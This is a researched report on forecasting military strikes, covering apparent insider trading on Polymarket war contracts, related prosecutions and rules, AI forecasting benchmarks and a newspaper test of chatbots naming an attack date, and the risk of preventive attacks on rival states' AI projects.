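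The market then implied a 17% chance of a strike, up from 7% the day before. With about a day left, the price would have fallen to about 3% if the daily risk had not changed. The rise was therefore a real warning, though most readers would have dismissed 17%. Nobody has shown whether insiders or public signs caused it. If the six accounts paid an average of 15 cents a share, they staked only about $210,000, while Quartz put total trading on the timing of the strikes and the fate of Iran's supreme leader at more than $529 million.

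Luck may explain these wins, since people noticed the accounts only after they had won. Traders could bet on dozens of deadlines, and new users who chose the wrong ones attracted no attention. Luck is less plausible for the six new accounts that bought the same cheap contract just before a secret operation, although one person may have controlled them all.

Bets that look informed can still lose. The Adam Smith Institute's *But, but, insider information is the very point of prediction markets* quotes a news report about eight accounts, created around 21 March, that bet nearly $70,000 on a US–Iran ceasefire by the end of the month. Experts saw signs of inside knowledge, but American forces were still operating inside Iran on 3 April, so the bets seem to have lost.

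### Looking for insiders across the whole platform

Researchers have tried to avoid picking out famous winning bets by applying one rule to every market. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) covers 435,672 markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It counts a "longshot" whenever one account spends at least $2,500 within an hour at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of the 66,425 longshots, 14% won, but in military and defence markets 52% won, even though their prices implied a chance of 35% at most.

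The Collective examined betting on the American strike on Iran on 21 June 2025. Mostly in the hours before the bombing, traders placed 19 longshots, worth $164,292, on contracts with deadlines from 21 to 23 June. They placed only one on the contracts for 19 and 20 June. Eight accounts made $1.8 million from the winning contracts. Four of them sold almost nothing before settlement, though most traders who are unsure of the result take some profit when the price jumps.

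This is the strongest statistical evidence of leaks about military action, but the Collective itself lists chance and mispricing as other explanations. If traders underestimate the risk of strikes, longshot bets on them will win more often than their prices imply, even without insiders. The 52% figure may also depend on a few attacks that each settled many contracts. The Collective also found that winning longshots outnumbered losing ones in most of the last 12 hours before settlement. Settlement can come after the event, so some of the late winners may have been reading the news.

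Mitts and Ofir screened more broadly, examining more than 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of an account and a market on five signals: the bet's size compared with other people's bets, its size compared with the trader's usual bets, its profit, its timing, and how one-sided the trader's betting was. They flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million more than expected. When they shuffled the data to test for chance, no shuffled version came close to that win rate.

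But profit is one of the five signals, so the screen favours winners from the start. Mitts and Ofir also concede they can't see a trader's other positions, so a suspicious bet may have been a hedge. They call $143 million a lower bound because the screen ignores sellers and small positions. It isn't a lower bound on profits from leaked secrets, though, because Mitts defines non-public information more broadly. In Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, he says he would also include detailed private models of the 2024 election.

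A third method measures how much of a price's movement came before the news. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases*, defines a leakage score:

leakage score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

A contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April 2026 opened at 0.25 and stood at 0.335 just before forces entered on 3 April. It paid 1, so 11% of the total rise (0.085/0.75) came before they entered. The price had fallen over the last day and did not move in the last two hours before the news, whereas a rush of insiders would have pushed it up.

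The method rarely works on a larger scale. In *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), Nechepurenko started with 12,708 markets and could calculate a score for only 88. Just 12 of those scores stayed stable when the assumed time of the news shifted slightly. The typical score was negative, in large part because a contract's price normally falls as days pass without the event, so these results can't show that insiders are rare in war markets.

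### Who makes money from timing?

Leaks matter for warnings only if they improve the price. Fan and colleagues tested this by splitting the profit on each trade into "whether" and "when" parts, as they did with the forecast score. For one share of a contract:

profit = G × (Y − π) + Y × (y − G)

π is again the price for the last deadline, and G is the trader's price divided by π. Y is 1 if the event happens by the last deadline, and y is 1 if it happens by the deadline the trader bet on. Someone who paid 0.20 a share on 21 February to bet on a strike on Iran by the 28th made a profit of 0.80 a share. With π at 0.75, G was 0.27, so 0.07 of the profit came from being right that a strike would happen and 0.73 from being right about the date.

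Across 9.3 million trades by 491,000 accounts, gains and losses from timing totaled $836 million, compared with $662 million from whether events happened. Among accounts that profited from timing, the top 1% made 80% of that profit.

Some of these traders were skilled. Among 13,241 accounts with timing results in at least five deadline ladders, Fan and colleagues estimate that 1.4% to 3.8% were skilled after allowing for luck. Among the 2,651 active in at least ten, the estimate is 7.0% to 10.7%. Of the accounts that did well in the first half of the data, 22.5% also did well in the second half, compared with 9.0% of the others.

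The skilled accounts look more like patient professionals who are good at pricing deadlines than like soldiers trading on secret information. They traded on many different questions, and in 62% of their volume they posted an offer and waited for someone to accept it, compared with 36% for other accounts. A person who knows that the bombers are in the air has little time to wait.

Fan and colleagues then tested whether anyone could have used these trades as a warning. They used current prices to predict whether an event would happen within one or three days, then added each group's net buying over the previous 24 hours. The groups included new accounts, the largest accounts and those skilled at timing. In the three-day test, predictions from prices alone ranked a day in the three days before an event above an ordinary day 93.5% of the time. Adding all the groups' net buying lowered this to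 92.3%, and no version of the test improved on prices alone by more than 0.1 percentage points.

That is good evidence against using large or new accounts as a warning a day or more ahead. It is weaker evidence about the last few hours, because the test took only one reading a day and could easily miss a bet placed 71 minutes before a strike. The skill test also left out anyone who bet on a single war and then stopped betting, which is what a leaker would probably do.

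Another study points the other way, but for the platform as a whole. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports that Gómez-Cram and colleagues classed 3.14% of Polymarket accounts as skilled and found that their orders predicted later price changes. The data include sports, elections and cryptocurrency, where traders rarely need inside information to be skilled. Gómez-Cram and colleagues separately flagged 1,950 accounts as suspected insiders, but nobody knows how many of them actually belong to insiders.

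### Soldiers in court

The criminal cases offer better evidence of who was betting, though most are unfinished.

| Accused | Alleged bets | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gannon Van Dyke, US Army master sergeant | Maduro's removal and US action in Venezuela | Trial began with jury selection on 7 December 2026 |
| Unnamed US service member | US action in Iran and Venezuela | Authorities were preparing charges in August 2026 |
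| Israeli reservist and a civilian | Timing of Israeli operations | Prosecutors indicted both after arrests in February 2026 |
| Israeli air force officer | Israeli operations | Prosecutors filed charges in May 2026 |
| Israeli air force major | Attacks in Iran and Yemen | Arrest reported in August 2026 |

Van Dyke's insider-trading trial is the first to involve a prediction market. *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, he spent $33,934 on 13 trades between 27 December and 2 January and made $409,881. Prosecutors say he helped plan and carry out the raid of 3 January. He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers have not conceded that he made the trades, but have suggested that public information could explain them.

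The alleged figures imply an average price of about 8 cents a share. If the prosecutors are right, an insider was buying for a week before the raid and the market still gave little warning.

The jury must also decide whether the contracts were bets or "swaps", a type of financial contract that federal commodities law covers. *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (Inquisitr, 2026) reports that the answer could determine three of the five charges. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that prosecutors had argued that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic".

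NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the second American suspect may have made more than $1 million. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli soldier arrested for placing Polymarket bets on attacks in Iran, Yemen* covers the Israeli cases. The officer charged in May claimed that "the entire Israel Air Force is involved in gambling", but a claim made as part of a defence is poor evidence of how common such betting is.

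### New rules

Mitts and Ofir identify gaps in American law that make these prosecutions difficult. Securities law probably doesn't cover contracts on wars. Wire fraud requires the stolen information to have commercial value to its owner, which a military plan may not have. They propose that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such contracts in the US, make clear that its anti-fraud rule covers soldiers and officials who break a duty of confidentiality.

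In March 2026 Polymarket published rules that ban trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and trading by people who can influence the outcome. It has since increased its monitoring, and by August it had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026). Enforcement is still hard because one person can run many accounts without proving their identity. Kalshi, the regulated US exchange, requires government identification.

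One bill in Congress would bar federal officials and staff from trading on non-public information. Mitts and Ofir doubt that it would have prevented the known cases, because other laws already cover soldiers and the bill would not apply to foreigners. The BETS OFF Act would go further and ban bets on war, terrorism, assassination and government actions. Neither had become law by August, when The Jerusalem Post reported that bills were still pending.

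### What counts as entering Iran

Traders also have to predict how a contract will be settled. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome to a system called UMA, and anyone can dispute it during a fixed period. Holders of UMA's digital tokens then vote on the dispute. The price of a contract is therefore roughly:

price = chance of the event × chance that the voters will count it

If a raid is 60% likely and has a 70% chance of meeting the contract's terms, the contract should cost 42 cents. A reader who takes 42% as the chance of a raid will underestimate it.

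The contract on US forces entering Iran, which drew $269 million in trading, shows how large this error can be. American forces entered on 3 April to rescue the crew of an F-15E fighter. Traders decided that a rescue did not qualify, and the average price fell from 26 cents that day to 1.5 cents on 5 April and 0.2 cents on the 8th, which implied almost no chance of a Yes. The contract settled as Yes on the 9th.

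This ruling may be consistent with Polymarket's refusal to pay out on an invasion of Venezuela, since "enter" is an easier test to meet than establishing control. But ambiguous wording is common in markets where insider trading is suspected. Nechepurenko's classifier could not sort 14 of the 32 markets connected with publicly documented suspicions, because words such as "strike" and "custody" had no single clear test.

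### Should anyone be able to bet on war?

The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, argues that these markets exist to bring private information into prices. Mitts makes a more modest case, that businesses benefit from knowing the odds of a war or a peace agreement and that traders provide those odds for free. Ordinary traders can provide much of that benefit using public news.

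One argument against insider trading is that Polymarket publishes trades immediately, so a soldier's bet can alert the enemy as well as the public. If prices became reliable an hour before a raid, the defending air force would probably benefit more than civilians would. Some traders already run software that looks for suspicious bets and copies them, which spreads the signal and makes its source harder to trace.

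Betting also gives people a reason to influence events and news reports. An official who has bet on a strike by Friday profits if the order comes on Friday instead of Saturday. News reports help settle many contracts, so a trader can gain by pressing a journalist to change a report of where a missile landed. Even without such abuses, insiders win money from other traders, who may then stop betting and leave the prices less informative.

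The Collective recommends checking identities, delaying suspicious payouts and offering fewer contracts on exact dates. In its sample of contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen, a winning $1,000 bet on a particular day earned about $9,000, against $1,325 for periods longer than a week. Exact dates therefore attract insiders most, but removing them would also remove the contracts that bear most directly on whether a strike is imminent. Identity checks look better because they would deter soldiers from betting while keeping those contracts. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that the public would lose little warning, at least a day or more before a strike.

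## Can AI systems forecast a strike?

How well AI systems forecast military strikes is unknown, because no published test covers enough strikes to measure it. By late 2026, the best systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions about all subjects taken together. An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model with software that searches the news, breaks a question into smaller ones and combines several forecasts. Some AI systems now trade on prediction markets. The founder of one start-up told the blogger Scott Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

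### Level with the best humans

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems and people on questions about future events. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that the top system, from the start-up Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

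In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reported that by the autumn the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the overall index, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models with no special tuning just over 61. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always said 50% would score 50. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

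The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, while the AI systems are still answering new ones, and the statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids this problem by giving a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI "bots" the same questions in the same season. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists every season so far:

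| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score is logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 means almost no difference. The professionals' lead in summer 2026 could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

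The Metaculus Cup is a public contest of about fifty questions each season. A bot came third in the spring 2026 Cup, which included a question about a US attack on Iran. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 17 September 2026) reported the first AI victory. In July, Metaculus users had put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%. Luck has a large effect on placings over only fifty questions, and de Neufville (2026) called such placings "exhibition results" in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, although he works with Preseen, one of the competing companies.

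### What the scores cover

None of these scores covers war alone, so a system could match the superforecasters overall and still miss every strike. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates the other half from data sources such as share prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia and ACLED, a database of political violence. Metaculus's spring questions ranged from Tesla's deliveries to elections and space, and Metaculus (2026) breaks down the results by type of question, not by subject. The bots did slightly worse than the professionals on yes-or-no questions, the usual form for questions about strikes, and better on numerical ones, though the samples were small.

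Results on the data questions probably overstate how well AI systems can forecast strikes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that language models are well suited to looking up figures and working out base rates. In its preliminary table, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on such questions by July. Questions from prediction platforms more often require judgment about one-off events, as forecasting a strike does. On the platform questions, only Cassi's system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecasters.

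People often also want a conditional forecast, such as the chance of an attack if talks fail. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI systems had improved but still trailed the top superforecasters.

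*What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tests models only on conflict. The models get 60 days of evidence about a war and predict whether deaths over the next two weeks will exceed the previous level by more than 30%. The 310 test cases come from Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and deaths rose by that much in 21% of them. The test is useful for aid agencies, but all five countries were already at war. Forecasting a strike is closer to what Mueller and Rauh called the hard problem, predicting an outbreak after a long peace.

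### Eleven moments in the war with Iran

Researchers could test AI forecasts on the war that began with the attack on Iran in February 2026 because no model's training data contained it. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, partly by interviewing five people in the Middle East about the events they remembered most vividly. For each moment, they collected articles that 12 news outlets had published before it, 158 for the first moment and 1,787 for the last. Models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash read the articles, up to a length limit, and answered 42 questions with checkable outcomes, giving a probability for each. Two researchers read every response to extract the probability.

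On 27 February, the day before the attack, the models' answers mostly concluded that the crisis had gone beyond bluffing. Claude's answer called the build-up "a trap of Trump's own making", because withdrawing so large a force without concessions would destroy his credibility. GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave a much higher probability than Claude did that Washington would prefer sanctions and diplomacy, because mediators had reported progress at the talks in Geneva. Claude was right, but similar signs in January had not been followed by an attack.

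Only three of the 42 questions came before the first strike, and they are poor tests of timing. One had no deadline and asked whether the United States was likely to strike Iranian territory. A week earlier, Polymarket traders already put the chance of a strike by the end of March at 63%, so answering "yes" required little foresight. Another question mentioned the announcement of "Operation Epic Fury", which revealed to the models that a named operation existed.

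Li and colleagues found that the models' reasoning was strongest on economic and logistical questions, such as shipping and energy, and less consistent on politics involving many actors. The models' early answers predicted that the war would stay contained, and later ones predicted a long struggle. Some of the reasoning the researchers praise looks weaker when compared with their own timeline. After the first strikes, the models' answers gave little weight to Iran's threats and predicted that it would aim at military targets. The timeline lists attacks on an oil refinery and a tanker within a day, and an Iranian apology to neighbouring countries by 6 March.

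The controls meant to keep later news from the models may also have failed at least once. An answer presented for 28 February discusses "the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei" as supreme leader, which the researchers' timeline dates to 3 March. Either the material included a later article or the answer belongs to another date. The researchers describe the exercise as a study of reasoning, not a benchmark, and they don't compare the models' probabilities with those of human forecasters or markets.

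### The news that a model reads

A model that forecasts from the news also inherits the slant of that news. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 111 Polymarket contracts about Ukraine, 65 of them about whether one side would control a town by a given date. The models predicted where the price would go over the next week, first from the market's description and price alone, and then with English-language news, a war map and traders' comments added.

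Given only the market price, the models overestimated the chance of Russian capture by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with the later market price. Adding the English material raised this to 3.4 points. When that material increased the forecast chance of capture, the increase was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. In the models' written reasoning, "if Russia succeeds" appeared 60 times and "if Ukraine succeeds" never appeared. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the bias towards capture, but didn't consistently make the forecasts more accurate.

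A fourth model, whose training data included the outcomes, made the same proportion of wrong pushes, and Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from the sources. That is plausible, but the choice of contracts may explain some of these errors. Only 3 of the 65 territorial contracts resolved Yes, so most prices eventually fell towards zero, and a push that raised a forecast would usually look wrong.

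The study is about whether attacks succeed, not whether they begin, and the bias could go the other way before a war. In the winter of 2021–22, most English-language experts thought a full invasion of Ukraine was unlikely, so a model given their articles would have leaned towards predicting that it would not happen.

### Copying the market price

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each question that comes from a prediction platform, so a system can score well by repeating that price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but independent calculations support the point.

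Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that on 11 August 2026 someone who submitted the displayed market price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters, who also saw prices, scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the price. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. This is a stricter test than matching the displayed price, because it uses the price from the day the forecasts were due, ten days later.

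A system that copied Polymarket's odds could have had an excellent average record without adding any warning beyond what the site already showed. On 27 February 2026, it would have given a 7% chance of a strike on Iran by the next day.

A model that forecasts independently can improve on the price even if it is less accurate. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combine the two like this:

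combined forecast = g + λ × (f − g)

Here g is the existing forecast from a market, crowd or statistical model, and f is the language model's. If the market says 20%, the model says 40% and λ is 0.25, the combined forecast is 25%. The best λ depends on past questions, where y is the outcome (0 or 1):

λ = − average of (f − g)(g − y) / average of (f − g)²

λ is positive if the model tended to be higher when the market was too low and lower when it was too high. A model that disagrees at random gets a λ near zero.

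Across 4,974 questions, the best of four openly available models, working without any news, had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones still improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%. Showing the models the existing forecast first cut the benefit by about half, because their forecasts then added less independent information. The gains were larger where few people traded or forecast. Models might therefore help with daily and weekly contracts on conflicts, which attract little money, but this is a guess, because ACLED's conflict data were only one of nine sources and the overall gain covers all subjects.

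### Four dates for one attack

On 25 February 2026, The Jerusalem Post (2026) published a test in which it asked four AI systems to "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran" and then pressed each to be more specific.

| System | Early answer | After more prompting or research |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 28 February | 28 February |
| ChatGPT | 1 March | 3 March |
| Gemini | Diplomatic events to watch, no date | Evening of 4 March to evening of 6 March |
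| Claude | Refused to give a date | 7 or 8 March |

The attack came on 28 February, and posts claiming that Grok had predicted the war spread within minutes. The newspaper itself concluded that Grok had guessed.

Suppose that an attack was certain to come in the 14 days after the test and equally likely on each. One random guess would be right one time in 14, or 7%. For four independent guesses:

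chance of at least one hit = 1 − (13/14)⁴ ≈ 26%

The four systems named eight of the 14 days between them, counting ChatGPT's two dates, Gemini's three days and Claude's weekend, so the chance that one of them could claim success was 57%. If each had named a single, different day, the chance would have been 4/14, or 29%. If no attack had come in those two weeks, hardly anyone would have remembered the test.

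Grok's correct date is some evidence of skill, but not much. If a skilled system would name the right day one time in four, and a random guess would be right one time in 14, a correct date is 3.5 times as likely from the skilled system. A prior 5% chance that Grok had such skill would then rise to about 16%. The increase should be smaller, because public events had already narrowed the choice. Talks were due in Geneva on 26 February, and Trump's deadline of 10 to 15 days ran out in the first week of March. If only eight days were plausible, the 5% would rise to about 10%. The second time Grok named 28 February adds little, since the forecast came from the same company's model, working from much the same news.

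Pressing the systems for precision didn't improve their answers. ChatGPT's date moved further from the correct one after longer research. Gemini added that the attack would "almost certainly" begin at night, to hide stealth bombers, which made its window sound more authoritative even though it was four days late. The question also presupposed an attack, so although all four systems eventually gave dates close together, this is weak evidence that they predicted an attack would happen.

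Claude's first answer was the most sensible, although part of its reasoning was wrong. It declined to give a date on the grounds that even the decision-makers did not yet know it. After the attack, The Jerusalem Post cited a Reuters report in which an Israeli defence official said that planners had set the launch date weeks in advance. No chatbot had access to those plans, and the public evidence even suggested a later attack, since a senior US official had told Reuters that the forces would not all be in place until mid-March.

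A better question would have asked for the probability of a strike on each of the next 14 days, and the probability of no strike in that period, so that anyone could score the answer.

### Too few wars to test on

The Jerusalem Post published the systems' answers three days before the attack, so no system could have had access to the outcome. In tests on past events, the outcome may already be in a model's training data. Khandoga and colleagues confirmed that the model trained on data from after the events had learned the results, because it predicted prices 10.4% better than an assumption of no change. Li and colleagues cite research that found it unreliable to instruct a model to answer as if it had no information about the outcome. Tiwari and colleagues required at least 31 days between the end of a model's training data and the date of each question, but concede that they can't rule out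 leaks.

Famous wars are especially likely to appear in a model's training data, because so many people write about them afterwards. Of the six attacks that people usually argue over, only those on Venezuela and Iran in early 2026 would be a fair test for a model with training data up to December 2025.

Even without leaks, strikes are too rare to distinguish good systems from mediocre ones quickly. Suppose one system warns before 60% of strikes and another before 40%. Showing that the first is better would take about 100 strikes, by the usual statistical standard of an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fan and colleagues found 49 strikes in almost four years of Polymarket contracts, many of them in the same few crises. At that pace the comparison would take nearly eight years, but companies replace their models every few months.

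A year of weekly forecasts would show how often an AI system warns of attacks that don't come. Each week, the system would give the chance of a strike within seven days in each of 20 tense confrontations. It would have to answer without seeing market prices, and someone would have to publish each forecast before the week began. When Alexander tried one company's AI forecaster, a forecast took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, a year of forecasts from one system would cost about $8,300.

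## What does this record imply for forecasts of war driven by AI?

People often confuse two predictions about wars that AI could cause. One is that a state will attack a rival's laboratories, data centres or chip supply to keep the rival from pulling ahead in AI. The other is that AI will start a war or speed it up because armed forces rely on it to find targets, interpret warnings or advise on escalation. Evidence for one prediction is little help with the other, because bombs could hit a data centre in a war that has nothing to do with AI, and bad advice from software could push two governments into a war over fishing rights.

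### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

The best-known argument that states may fight over AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 report by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in every important field, could dominate all others, and that one that lost control of it would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore disable such a project before it succeeded, through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing. Governments that expected this would hold back from trying. The three call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

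A peaceful decade would not show whether forecasts of war driven by AI are right. If nobody bombs a data centre, the threat of an attack may have worked or may never have existed. The same problem arises when a government says its warning averted an attack.

Hardly anyone has put numbers on the argument. An exception is Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, who gives three probabilities, each assuming that the previous step has happened:

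- 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence
- 60% that China would then mount attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months
- 60% that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war

Multiplied together, these probabilities give about 25%, which Delaney offers as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. But the figure for China's attacks already includes a six-month delay, so the chance of such a delay is at least 42% (0.7 × 0.6). The other 17 points are the chance that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome closest to war. The 25% would also fall to 8% if every step were 20 points less likely, and rise to 58% if every step were 20 points more likely. Delaney sets no end date, and the possible attacks range from hacking to nuclear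 explosions high above the United States, so nobody will be able to score the forecast.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts most of this chain. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike, because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small, uneven advances. Governments that adopted MAIM, he warns, would watch each other with near-paranoia and might start a war over a misreading. He adds that neither government seems to think this way so far. American officials assume they are ahead, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

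Opinion in Washington and Beijing is the most useful of these points for a forecaster, because a preventive attack requires leaders who believe they are about to lose. It is also the easiest for outsiders to misjudge. In 2021, most analysts assumed that Putin saw the downsides of invading Ukraine as they did.

Better computer security at AI projects could make an attack on them more violent. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), mutual threats of sabotage are stable only if each side can see and disrupt the other's projects. If those projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) should not want data centres to have the highest level of cybersecurity.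 However, weaker security would also make it easier for intelligence services to steal from AI companies.

### When a preventive attack would pay

James Fearon's bargaining theory, introduced earlier to explain wars that start from secret information, also covers wars that start from fear of the future. Suppose again that two states dispute something worth 100, that war would cost each side 15, and that one side has a 60% chance of winning. This time its chance will fall to 10% once its rival has advanced AI. Fighting now is worth 60 − 15 = 45 to it. If it waits, the rival will expect 90 − 15 = 75 from a war and will concede at most 25. The rival can promise to be generous later, but nothing would hold it to the promise. A preventive attack therefore pays when

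expected fall in the chance of winning > combined cost of war, as a share of the stakes

In this example, the fall is 50 points and the combined damage from a war is 30, so the threatened side attacks. If both sides have nuclear weapons and each expects a war to do it 60 points of damage, the combined damage is 120. No fall can be that large, so the threatened side never gains by attacking.

Fearon takes a similar view of AI in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most important tasks. Fearon argues that AGI could not make a government confident of destroying a well-protected nuclear force, because thousands of untested steps would all have to work. Guests of the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez agree that even a 95% effective first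 strike would leave the stakes unchanged. Such a strike against 600 warheads would leave 30.

Fearon guesses that a premeditated nuclear first strike prompted by AI is "not likely", and that mutual fear in a crisis already under way is the greater risk. His guess doesn't cover a raid on a data centre, which would be far less dangerous for the attacker unless it escalated. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same volume, considers such raids and calls preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AI race. He adds that China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, learn from them and put the technology to better use, in which case an attack would defeat China's own strategy.

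RAND has studied the question most closely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. According to the newsletter Import AI, the revision lists four factors: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

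This is a careful framework, but one reader may take "low" as 1% and another as 15%, the same weakness that Sherman Kent found in "serious possibility". The danger also depends on beliefs, which can change faster than technology. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises that simulated the US government's response to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought that AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response. Players in an exercise risk nothing, so this shows only the direction of that belief's effect, not its size.

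### What happened to nuclear programmes

The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, because the attackers wanted to keep a rival from acquiring a technology that would change the balance of power. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in February 2026.

Governments have considered attacks on nuclear programmes more often than they have carried them out. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet programme in the 1940s and China's in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's in 1969, Egypt considered attacking Israel's in the 1960s, and India considered attacking Pakistan's in the 1980s. The United States drew up plans to attack North Korea's in 1994. None of these attacks took place.

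The estimate for AI depends heavily on which of these cases a forecaster counts:

| Reference class | Record | Implied chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that explored building nuclear weapons | 3 of about 30 suffered a preventive attack | 10% over a programme's life |
| Programmes that a rival seriously considered attacking | 3 of 8 | 38% over a programme's life |
| Rivals that both had nuclear weapons | No attack meant to halt the other's programme in about 250 years of rivalry | About 4% a decade |

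The 250 years are the combined length of the rivalries between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia since 1949, the United States and China since 1964, Russia and China since 1964, India and Pakistan since 1998, and the United States and North Korea since 2006. Applied to that record, Laplace's rule, used earlier for Taiwan, gives an estimate of about 0.4% a year. The estimate is rough because the years are far from independent.

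The 38% is probably too high even for the kind of case it describes, because attacks on reactors become public, while plans that leaders dropped become known only if archives open. The figure also applies only once a government is seriously considering an attack. If there were a 20% chance that the United States or China would seriously consider attacking the other in the next ten years, the chance of an attack would be about 8%, before any allowance for nuclear retaliation.

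One question that could be scored is whether the United States or China will openly use military force on the other's territory, with the declared or obvious aim of halting its AI work, before the end of 2036. The record of nuclear-armed rivals, which gives 4%, seems the best starting point because the fear of retaliation is the same. A forecaster might raise this if leaders came to see superintelligence as more decisive than nuclear weapons, and lower it because the targets are so numerous. Nobody can measure either adjustment, so any answer between 1% and 10% would be hard to fault. Both zero and the 38% that a reader might take from the cases of Iraq, Syria and Iran would be mistakes.

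AI differs from nuclear programmes in ways that make even this range uncertain. Israel hit the Iraqi reactor before it began operating, and governments broadly agree on what weapons-grade uranium or a nuclear test means. AI has no such thresholds. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre, but the same building can serve online shops and train a military model. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' volume, argue that verifying how it is used would require access to states' military and economic secrets. The Iraqi and Syrian programmes each depended heavily on one reactor, whereas the American AI industry could move work to other sites. Iran had far fewer sites, and its attackers still struck again within nine months.

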